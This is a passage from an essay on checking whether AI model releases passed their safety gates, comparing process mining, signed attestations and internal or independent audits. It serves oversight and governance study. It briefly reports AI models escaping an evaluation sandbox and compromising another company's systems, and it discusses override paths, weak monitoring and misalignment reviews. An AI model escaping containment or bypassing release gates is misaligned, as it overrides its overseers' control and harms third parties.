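Their specific tests were more conclusive than the map. Every payment followed an invoice with the same reference number, and no one had both signed and released the same order. In 21 cases, however, the person who released an order also recorded the arrival of the goods. That person could approve a purchase and then confirm a delivery that never came. The researchers investigated and found that the firm's system was not set up to keep these two roles separate. This was evidence from outside the log that the control was weak, but there was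 no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A random sample of 100 lines would have had only a 19% chance of including any of the 21 cases.

Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of event logs*, later tested internal controls on the full log of a large European bank. Besides violations of segregation of duties, they looked for unusual paths, weekend work, very slow cases and employees involved in several potential violations. Some of these are better described as leads, since weekend work, for example, may be a sign of fraud or of an approaching deadline.

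The City of Vienna's auditors give the most candid account of what such patterns turn out to mean. They examined all 2,550 cases in a purchasing process from 2019, and Handler and Preslmayr (2023), in *Case Study*, report these results among others:

| Pattern in the records | How often | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice came before the order | About 7% of cases | Some employees had bought things without prior authorisation |
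| Nobody released the order | 17% of invoiced orders | Permitted, since all were office supplies, which need no release |
| Someone without the authority released an order above €20,000 | One case | A possible weakness in internal controls |
| The record of the required invoice check was missing | Some invoices | Unclear whether anyone had made the check |

The largest number in the table was for harmless cases, and the case that might matter most occurred only once. Two people had released that expensive order, as the rules required, so a test that only counted approvals would have passed it. The auditors also had to know who was entitled to release an order of that size. A developer that checks whether a sign-off exists, but not who gave it, could miss the same kind of violation.

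Preparing the data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. According to Handler and Preslmayr, data existed for only some of the steps they wanted to examine, and it was spread over several tables. One order could have many invoices and one invoice could cover many orders, so they needed separate data sets for questions about orders and questions about invoices. They revised the data conversion several times before they trusted the result. They also had no direct access to the live systems, so they had to ask the department under audit for the data they needed to check their work.

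They could not reliably state what percentage of cases followed the prescribed process, because they had to simplify the process to analyse it at all. They had much more success with narrow questions, such as whether every expensive order had been released by two authorised people. This suggests that the method is more promising for a board member who wants to know about sign-off than for a company that hopes to publish a single compliance score.

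Vienna was not unusually slow. In her talk *Process Mining at Deloitte* (2012), Jans said she spent eight to nine months finding and preparing data for her own analysis, with help from process owners and IT staff. The raw records are a by-product of work, but turning them into a usable event log can be a substantial project. CAAF's *Process Mining* (2021), a guide for public-sector auditors, reasonably concludes that the method has to save auditors work elsewhere or show them something they could not otherwise see.

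Full coverage also creates follow-up work for auditors. In answer to a question at the BPM Conference, Jans acknowledged that conformance checking produces more deviations than auditors can feasibly inspect by hand. They must then either go back to sampling or find a partly automated way to sort the deviations. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* describes false alarms so numerous that they can incapacitate an internal audit department. Vienna's auditors also sampled, but only from the irregular cases. This is better than sampling from all transactions, provided that the first check flagged the right ones.

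### IT changes, the closest analogue to model releases

Changes to a company's IT systems resemble model releases more closely than purchasing does. Someone requests a change, others assess its risk and test it, and a person or a board may have to approve it before it reaches the systems that customers depend on. Many companies follow ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. Under ITIL, riskier changes go to a *change advisory board*, which has roughly the role of a safety committee.

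Rabobank, a Dutch bank, supplied records of this kind for the 2014 BPI Challenge, a contest in which participants analyse a real organisation's data. The bank mainly wanted to know how changes affected its service desk's workload, so the contest was not designed to find bypasses. But *ITIL Process and Impact Analysis at Rabobank ICT*, by Thaler, Knoch and colleagues, also compared the records with the ITIL standard.

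Thaler and colleagues found that Rabobank generally planned, scheduled and processed the 18,000 changes in the data as ITIL recommends. They could not find the reviews that ITIL expects, because nothing in the database tables identified them. Rabobank may have skipped the reviews or stored their results elsewhere.

The records of board approval have a similar gap. About 98% of the changes did not need the board's approval, and 374 did. The table of changes has a field for whether a change needed approval, but none for whether or when the board gave it. An analyst could list the 374 changes but could not tell whether any of them had gone ahead without approval. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if its release form has a box marked "safety review required" but the outcome of the review is in somebody's email.

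Rabobank put 49 changes in its highest risk class, "major business change", and 24 of those needed no board approval. Thaler and colleagues infer that the bank had adapted ITIL so that the need for approval depended on the type of change as well as its risk. They may well be right, but a team that mislabelled a change to avoid the board would leave the same record. Teams may have had a motive to do so, since changes that needed approval took 65 days to start on average, compared with 12 days for all changes. The data include only 34 emergency changes, so teams probably did not often avoid the board by declaring false emergencies.

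Some of the timestamps are also doubtful. The start and end times were identical for 36% of the changes, and 63 changes supposedly began after their records had been closed. The latest start date was in March 2021, seven years after the contest. No working clock could have produced that date, so someone presumably typed it in. The independence that Jans and colleagues value in a log does not extend to fields that staff fill in themselves, so an analyst can't assume that a column labelled "actual start" is accurate.

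Another audit came closer to finding a skipped release gate. Compact describes how an auditor checked changes to an international company's business software, SAP, as part of an audit of its financial statements. SAP moves each change in a package called a *transport*. Engineers prepare the transport in a development environment, import it into a quality environment for checks, and then promote it to production, the live system. A model moves in much the same way from a training cluster to a test server and then to users.

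The auditor examined 577 transports. Some had only a few events and others had more than 3,000, partly because engineers had sent the same change to several systems and the log repeated the events for each. The first process map was too tangled to read, so the auditor made separate maps for different source systems. Of the 577 transports, 36, or about 6%, had not followed the designed path. One had skipped the quality environment and gone straight from development to production. Another had moved back and forth between production and quality several times, so the auditor concluded that it had probably gone live before it was ready.

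The log is fairly strong evidence that the transport skipped the quality environment, since the software that moved the package also recorded the move. It does not establish why. Compact calls the transport a violation but reports no explanation from the client, and an emergency procedure might have allowed the direct route. A normal path would not prove that anyone tested the change either, because a transport can pass through a quality environment without being checked. Of all the published cases, this is probably the closest to what an analyst would find in an AI developer's deployment records. The analyst would probably get a short list of releases that took the wrong path and need to discuss each one with the people involved.

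### Software development

Researchers tried process mining on software teams before auditors took it up. In the late 1990s, Jonathan Cook, Lawrence Votta and Alexander Wolf compared records of software processes with models of the intended work, and asked whether departures from the model were associated with worse outcomes. That question also matters for safety gates, because a company would want to know which of its rules prevent harm and which only create paperwork.

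Rubin, Lomazova and van der Aalst (2014), in *Agile Development with Software Process Mining*, count Cook and Wolf's work among the first examples of process mining, but say that later applications rarely addressed how to improve software processes. They add that mining code repositories had also received little attention, although it could work well.

Their own case was a European travel company's reservation system, with over 8 million lines of code, that a team of more than 100 people had built over five years. The team used Scrum, a method of working in short cycles called sprints, and analysed the system's logs after each sprint. After the first few sprints, the team noticed that people were not using the software as its designers had expected, but did not know exactly how their use differed. Process maps then showed in detail what travel agents did and helped the team find the causes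 of slow performance.

This is a success for process mining, but it concerns how customers used a product and how the product ran. Nobody checked whether the team had tested or approved each version before delivering it. Rubin and colleagues judged for themselves that the method worked well, without comparing the project with one that did not use it. The team also had to extend the system's logging first, including adding a component to record what travel agents did.

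*Software Development Process Mining* (Caldeira, 2021) reports doctoral research on an earlier step, the writing of the code. Caldeira collected events from developers' code editors in three scenarios. He used them to reconstruct the developers' working patterns, and he accurately forecast the code's complexity from process data alone. He preferred editor events partly because software repositories, the usual source for such research, have several known flaws.

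Caldeira's results suggest that development work leaves regular patterns that software can detect. They are not direct evidence about bypasses, because a programmer's sequence of edits and test runs is a habit rather than a rule someone could break. A developer interested in safety gates would learn more from records of who approved a change and what happened to it afterwards.

### Success stories and the missing trial

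Companies that sell process-mining software report much larger numbers than the auditors do. In one of Celonis's customer stories, 55% of an organisation's credit checks broke its guidelines because the same person approved the check and credited the invoice. In another, a telecommunications company with more than 100,000 employees found over 1,000 purchase orders without approval. Celonis names neither company, so outsiders can't ask how it confirmed the violations.

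The second story also omits how many purchase orders the company had in total and how many of the 1,000 needed approval, the two facts a reader would most need. Vienna's auditors found that nobody had released 17% of invoiced orders, and they would have had an equally striking story if they had stopped before learning that office supplies were exempt. Such stories are fair evidence that large companies use the method and find gaps in their records, but they are little help in estimating how often a gap is a real violation. They are also unlikely to feature a customer that spent nine months preparing data and found nothing.

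The more careful accounts also come from interested parties. KPMG sells audits, and Fluxicon, which hosts the Vienna series, sells the process-mining tool Disco. The Vienna series is more persuasive because it reports what went wrong, including the question its authors most wanted to answer and couldn't.

Another gap in the evidence, harder to fill with more case studies, is the number of violations an audit misses, since nobody knows the true total. The bank study partly addresses this by comparing two methods. The comparison shows that conventional auditors missed some violations, but it can't reveal violations that both methods missed. These may be the most important ones for a safety gate, because someone who wants to hide a bypass will try to leave no record of it.

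No published study has applied process mining to an AI developer's model releases. Researchers have applied related methods to merge requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval, and to the monitoring of a deployment system, but neither application involved a developer's safety gates for a new model. The case for using process mining on model releases rests on their resemblance to purchase orders and SAP transports.

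A developer could test the method on its own records without publishing anything sensitive. It might take a year of releases that its internal reviewers had already examined, as the bank study did with procurement, and give the logs to an analyst who had not seen the reviewers' findings. People with access to minutes and email could then check whether each deviation was a bypass. To estimate how many bypasses the method misses, the developer could also have engineers stage a few in a test environment, by several different routes, and count how many the analyst finds.

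## The case for enforcing and signing each step

Process mining finds a bypass only after it has happened. In the hypothetical release R-17, outside users had the model for more than a day before anyone recorded a sign-off. Proponents of enforcement would have the pipeline block deployment until the sign-off was recorded, which would prevent bypasses on that path. If the officer had approved R-17 in a meeting on 11 March without recording it, the pipeline would have stopped on the 12th, someone would have asked the officer to record the approval, and the release would have gone out slightly late with a clear record.

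Proponents also argue that signed records are better evidence. A row in a ticketing database shows only that some person or program with write access put it there. An attestation carries a digital signature, made with the signer's secret key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the attestation includes the model's artifact digest, it connects a particular signer to a particular file, which a ticket marked "model approved" does not.

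### Gates in the release pipeline

Many software teams already use such gates. On GitHub, a platform that hosts code and runs CI/CD pipelines, owners can require a review and a set of passing tests before anyone merges a change into the main version. GitHub's *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* adds that owners can also require approval from a reviewer who did not contribute to the change. This is the same rule as "approver and author differ" in a declarative model, but GitHub enforces it before the merge.

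GitHub can also protect a deployment *environment*, a named destination such as "production". A pipeline job aimed at that environment waits until a listed person approves it, a set delay has passed or an outside system approves it. Owners can list up to six reviewers and can stop people from approving their own deployments. Until the job passes these rules, it cannot read the environment's secrets, which might include the passwords for the production servers. Because the deployment needs those secrets, enforcement doesn't rely on engineers remembering a policy.

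A safety officer who approves a deployment job may not know exactly which weights it will deploy. An *admission check* addresses this by examining the file itself. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a check that looks up the attestations for a model's digest and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model, writing an audit record in every case. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub. The check quarantines the file because it has no signature and its format can run hidden code when someone loads it. The check also lists what is missing.

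The proposal has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often the check stops harmless files and how often people grant exceptions, which would help a developer estimate the burden of strict gates. They designed the check mainly for malicious files from outside, and the only evaluations on their list are minimal ones such as regression tests. A developer could presumably add a safety review to that list.

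Admission checks can also treat any missing record as a failure, whereas a gap found in log analysis may have more than one explanation, as with the missing reviews in Rabobank's change records. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose gates that code written by AI agents cannot pass if a record is missing or unverifiable. They would put these gates on the delivery platform rather than in the agent's own tools, because an agent that never loaded a rule can still produce a change. Their paper describes a design and does not report it in operation. Such strict gates will sometimes delay a team that did everything except file the record.

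### in-toto, step by step

The best-developed scheme for signing a whole sequence of steps is in-toto, which Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) designed for software. The project's owner first writes and signs a *layout*, which lists the required steps, who may perform each one, and which files go in and come out. The person or system that performs each step then signs a *link*, a record of the cryptographic hashes of the step's input and output files. Like an artifact digest, a file's hash changes whenever the file does.

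For the five-step release policy, the layout might cover the four steps before deployment:

| Step | Input files | Output file | Who may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Checkpoint from training | Registered weights | Model registry |
| Evaluate | Registered weights | Results | Evaluation pipeline |
| Review | Results | Review memo | Any two members of the safety team |
| Sign off | Registered weights, review memo | Approval | Safety officer |

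The deployment pipeline then verifies the release before it starts:

1. It checks that a trusted owner signed the layout and that the layout has not expired.
2. For each step, it discards any link without a valid signature from an authorised signer and counts the rest. With only one signature on the review, the release fails.
3. It compares the hashes. The weights in the evaluation link must match the weights in the registration link, the results under review must match the results from the evaluation, and so on.
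4. It runs any *inspections*, which are extra checks on the finished files, and repeats the comparison.

This is conformance checking with cryptographic evidence. The layout is the normative model, and the links replace the event log. SLSA, a related specification, similarly describes verification as comparing an artifact's actual history with what its users expect.

Process mining needs a case identifier in the event log to show which records belong together, while in-toto connects records through matching hashes. The in-toto verifier gives a pass or a fail, so no average can hide a bypass. Unlike an alignment, it does not search for the most favourable explanation.

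The link format in the 2019 paper has no timestamp. The layout's expiry date prevents the use of old rules, but a rule that evaluations must be less than 30 days old would need an extra field or inspection.

Torres-Arias and colleagues examined 30 past attacks on software supply chains and judged that in-toto, as three projects had deployed it, could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. By 2019, companies were using it to protect more than 8,000 cloud deployments. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, although its designers assessed it themselves and the cases were attacks on software. One of their stated goals, closer to a safety gate, was to prevent any release without a release engineer's sign-off, partly because teams had shipped unfinished versions by accident.

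### SLSA levels and signed weights

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can rely on software's *provenance*, the record of its inputs and build process. Its Build track has three levels above zero. At level 1, the provenance exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it, which deters forgery by people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, the platform also keeps its signing keys away from the build steps and stops one build from influencing another.

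In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a track for source code. The track's top level requires two trusted people to agree on every change to a protected branch. Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, any edits the author makes during review also need review, and approval in one context does not carry over to another. An AI developer might want a similar rule for fine-tuned variants that it releases based on the original model's evaluations. SLSA is still developing tracks for build environments and dependencies.

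None of these SLSA levels covers safety evaluations, so a dangerous model could meet them all. But SLSA provenance uses in-toto's format for signed statements. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for attested builds, points out that this format also suits code reviews and test results. One artifact can have several such statements, added over its life.

Model weights need slightly different treatment because a large model consists of many big files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the developer hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that developers sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature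 just before a machine loads the weights into memory.

Adoption has begun with published models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF, the foundation behind the standard, has integrated it into Kaggle, Google's model hub. The tool for making these signatures reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The signatures protect people who download models, but they don't show that developers of closed models check signatures before loading weights onto their own servers.

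Signing the weights also meets only the lowest of CoSAI's three maturity levels. A gate that requires proof of evaluation and sign-off needs the highest level, at which developers attach structured claims about the model, and software checks those claims against a policy. Poor usability may slow progress towards that level. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that hard-to-use tools can lead to misconfiguration or skipped verification.

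### One model from evaluation to serving

Suppose a developer evaluates a new model, R-18, whose digest begins with 4c1e. The evaluation pipeline, the reviewers and the safety officer each sign an attestation that includes this digest. An admission check at the entrance to the production servers might then meet any of these files:

| File at the gate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Weights 4c1e with all three attestations | Admitted |
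| Weights 4c1e with no review attestation | Refused, because a required attestation is missing |
| Weights 9b07, after another night of training | Refused, because all the attestations are for 4c1e |
| Weights e52d, a compressed copy of 4c1e | Refused, unless a signed record connects the two digests and the policy accepts it |

The compressed copy is likely to cause the most trouble in practice. Developers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run, and this changes the digest even when nobody has done anything wrong. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a signed record that one file is a quantised version of the other. That record proves where the file came from, but the two versions may behave differently. In the paper's tests, a quantised model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge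 benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The release policy therefore has to specify which tests the developer must repeat after quantising.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether the model served to users is the one that was evaluated. It runs the evaluation in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement of what ran inside. The hardware signs the result and the hashes of the model, test code and test data. A second sealed environment later serves the model. Before answering any prompts, it hashes the weights and aborts if the hash differs from the one in the evaluation record. Schnabl and colleagues note that this also prevents honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

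The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without the protection. Its developers expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use. Since then, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) has reported the first evaluation of a frontier-class proprietary model by outside benchmark developers with cryptographic guarantees. The evaluation took a lot of coordination between people, and a standard automated pipeline remains a goal. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) finds that the key-management infrastructure needed to do this for publicly served models does not yet exist.

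A developer that only wants to stop its own mistakes can compare digests with ordinary signed records and doesn't need sealed hardware, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such a system is easier to spoof. Sealed hardware is mainly useful for convincing outsiders, and even then it offers no protection if the developer controls the whole attestation system.

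### Side routes, overrides and changed settings

Critics of relying on enforcement reply that an admission check covers only the releases that go through it. A developer might require three attestations for new weights but let an engineer edit the system prompt directly. The check never runs on that edit, so it neither blocks nor records it. System prompt changes were behind failures of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

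The developer can put prompts, filters and feature flags behind gates as well, but it first has to know about every route, and process discovery helps find those routes. For weights, it can also compare the digests of the models on its servers with those the gate admitted. Any model whose digest the gate did not admit bypassed it.

Most gates also have an emergency override. If a live model starts leaking private data at night, a company will want an engineer to ship a fix without waiting for the safety officer. In March 2023, GitHub began letting administrators bypass all protection rules on an environment and force waiting jobs to proceed, which it calls "break glass" (GitHub, 2023). According to Datadog's *GitHub a branch protection requirement was overridden by a repository administrator*, the rules protecting a branch of code do not apply to administrators by default. A company could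 therefore believe that every change needs sign-off when the rule binds only staff who are not administrators.

Overrides are also events, however, so analysts can mine them. Datadog, a monitoring company, offers a rule that watches GitHub's audit log for overrides and prompts someone to check whether each was authorised. If a company made 3,000 changes and twelve involved overrides, those twelve are an obvious place to start. An override is not necessarily a bypass, since the policy may allow emergency releases with a review afterwards.

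The analyst will usually need more than the override record. According to *GitHub Audit logs queries*, by the security company Panther, GitHub's log shows that someone overrode the protection, but not explicitly what they did while it was off. Panther therefore offers a query that collects the same user's other events from around that time, which is a small-scale version of building a trace.

Override records can also be wrong. Between 6 and 11 January 2023, a bug caused GitHub to log false override events. GitHub's *False-alert flags will appear in audit logs* (2023) explains that the company never deletes security log events, even erroneous ones, so it flagged these events as false alerts. This is a sensible way to correct a log because an analyst can see both the original entry and the correction.

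Administrators can also switch a gate off temporarily, as they can in purchasing systems. SLSA addresses this with *control continuity*, which means an organisation can claim to have enforced a control only from a specific starting point, and any change that enters while the control is off resets that point. If a developer turned its sign-off gate on in January and a release went out while the gate was off for two hours in June, the developer could claim continuous enforcement only from June. An analyst would then examine those two hours closely.

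The meaning of "approved" can change as well. GitHub has tightened its definition because the earlier one allowed some unreviewed changes into protected branches. Pipelines may also grant excess permissions, some of which allow a job to alter the test results or attestations that a gate relies on. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026) examined 12,915 jobs in workflows from popular GitHub repositories and found that 46.3% had more permissions than they needed. The paper's system, also called Granite, limits each step to the permissions it needs and slowed steps by an average of 7.9%.

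### What a signature proves

A valid attestation shows that someone with the right key signed a particular statement. It does not establish that the statement is true or complete, as Kainan and Hershman note. Torres-Arias and colleagues call one version of this problem a *fake check*, in which someone with a stolen or misused key signs for a step that never happened. They treat it as one of the milder failures, since a false test report cannot by itself alter the software. It is much more serious for a safety gate, because the step exists to produce the report. Requiring two signatures helps, as long as the signers don't simply trust each other.

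Perhaps more often, the step will have been done, but not well. The Anthropic evaluations that lacked basic elicitation techniques could have produced genuine signatures on the correct digest, and an admission check would have let the model through. CoSAI likewise notes that model signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

The layout needs protection too, since anyone who controls the owner's key can rewrite the rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an agency sign its approved configuration when it adopts the policy and enter it in a *transparency log*, a public record that outsiders can check. The agency could still change its rules later, but it could not pretend that the new rules had always applied. A developer could do the same with its release policy.

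### Keeping the logs intact

Both process mining and enforcement need records that the people who make releases cannot secretly change. Signatures only partly solve this. They reveal edits to a signed record, but as Kainan and Hershman point out, they don't prevent anyone from deleting it.

*Append-only* storage accepts new entries and refuses edits or deletions. An administrator may be able to turn this protection off, so many systems also use *hash chaining*, in which each entry contains a hash that depends on the one before:

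hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later entry. The version-control system Git works this way, so removing an old revision changes the identifiers of all the revisions built on it. *Hardware-Enforced Integrity and Provenance for Distributed Code Deployments* (2021) applies the same idea to software releases, with each tool's record containing a hash of the records attached to its inputs.

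A chain alone is not enough if one person controls the entire log, because that person could rebuild the chain. The developer can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the release team, such as an auditor, who can then tell if anyone has rewritten or shortened the log. But a chain can't reveal an event that was never logged.

The developer should therefore also separate the people who make releases from those who administer the logs. GitHub can stream its audit log to another location, such as storage that the security team controls and release engineers cannot write to. When an organisation has to delete something for legal reasons, SLSA recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to do so, and logging the removal.

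The same separation should apply to AI agents that take part in releases. Kainan and Hershman propose keeping an agent's session logs where the agent cannot access them. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got past the isolation of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

Records can also disappear without wrongdoing. GitHub keeps the results of automated checks for 400 days, so results from 1 January are gone by early February of the next year. Someone starting an annual compliance review in March would find the first weeks of the previous year missing, unless the developer had copied those records elsewhere.

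## The case for human review of release decisions

A valid sign-off doesn't show that the safety officer read the evaluation results or had good reason to accept them. Proponents of human review argue that only a qualified person can check such a judgement, by reading the evidence behind it and questioning the people who made it.

A review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report supports human review of release decisions. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because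 of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

If the survey and the report had been steps in a release policy, their trace would have looked normal, with both completed in the right order. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Rules about the order of steps, the file or the date could not have caught this.

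### Auditors inside the company

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent internal audit team that would evaluate whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. He uses the auditing profession's Three Lines Model, in which the teams that build a product manage its risks first, specialist risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors, as the third line, provide assurance to the board.

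This arrangement would suit the board member who wants to know whether the safety officer signed off on all forty releases. The check covers the officer's own work, so an answer from someone who reports to the board is more credible.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. A system-level audit covers controls such as access restrictions, usage monitoring and incident response. It can assess whether the company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but measuring how often jailbreaks succeed takes a model-level audit. A governance-level audit examines whether human oversight and decision rights work independently and effectively, including in deployment decisions and in compliance with the company's scaling commitments.

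A system-level auditor might test whether the pipeline blocks an unsigned model, while a governance-level auditor would want to know whether the safety officer was free to refuse a release. If the officer approved all forty releases, the log looks the same whether or not the officer examined each one carefully. The governance-level auditor could ask which releases the officer had doubts about, what happened to those doubts, and whether anyone complained about any resulting delay.

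Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individuals can recognise ineffective practices. Capture is probably the most serious of these problems for safety gates, because senior managers are also the people most likely to want a release to go ahead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that internal auditors have some independence from product teams but consider it too little, on its own, to give outsiders credible assurance.

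### How much an outside review can establish

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose audits by independent third parties, at four *AI Assurance Levels*. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and rely less on the company's word. The table shows the parts most relevant to release decisions.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
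| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an interface, an organisation chart, the company's written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Records of governance decisions, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, interviews across several functions | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
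| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, and internal communications about safety and security | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody anticipated |

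Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

A level 1 audit would be little help to the board member. The auditors would learn what the sign-off rule was and who was responsible for it, but would largely have to take the company's word that people followed it. At level 2, auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. Brundage and colleagues say such auditors might conclude, for example, that they had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

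That would be a strong finding about one deployment. To extend it to all forty releases, the auditors would have to examine the other 39 or assume that the one they chose was typical. Level 2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

The auditors also make two technical checks beyond reading documents. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to verify that staff conducted them as described. This lets them examine the method closely, so they would have a fair chance of noticing a problem like the weak elicitation Anthropic found in its own early tests. They also develop statistical signatures of the model to confirm that the company deployed the version they audited. This has the same purpose as comparing artifact digests, but it presumably relies on the model's behavior, so it might work even where auditors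 cannot read the weights file.

Brundage and colleagues would automate some of the oversight. They suggest examining governance and release gates once or twice a year, reviewing each release as it happens, and continuously monitoring the things that change fastest, such as configuration, with automated tools. An auditor's conclusion about a system prompt that engineers edit every week, for example, could be out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want certifications to lapse automatically when something material changes. This makes their proposal close to streaming conformance checking, with human auditors interpreting the alarms.

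### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what reviewers gain from access to non-public material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting on goals their developers did not intend. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

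Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion about the risk while placing too much confidence in the monitoring.

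Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. More interviews might not have settled this, because Anthropic's staff may not know either.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. A log analyst would want to test this kind of process. A reviewer who works only from the report can judge whether the process sounds sensible, but has no release records to show whether staff followed it.

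METR had much deeper access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The work took roughly 27 person-weeks, mostly on a single question.

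The access affected how METR read the company's claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private reports differed. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up of less than a factor of 2, while the private версия gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

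If a developer's rules attach a gate to such a threshold, the log might contain only a completed assessment and the result "not crossed". A reviewer who read the private estimate would know how close the decision was and could ask who made it.

### Verdicts without the evidence

The public may see little of the evidence a reviewer relies on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where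 another expert might have disagreed.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts of both the redacted and unredacted reports, which allows a reviewer to judge whether the cuts are misleading.

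Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside groups could usefully verify commitments and audit compliance with safety policies, but worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that a third party could cleanly verify or falsify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She warns that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

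Her objection is strong against audits of whether a model is safe, but weaker against audits of release steps. A third party can check whether the officer signed off on a file before the first user had access, and two competent reviewers with the same records should usually agree on the answer. A developer could also publish that answer for all forty releases without revealing how it trains its models.

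### What an outside reviewer may see

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

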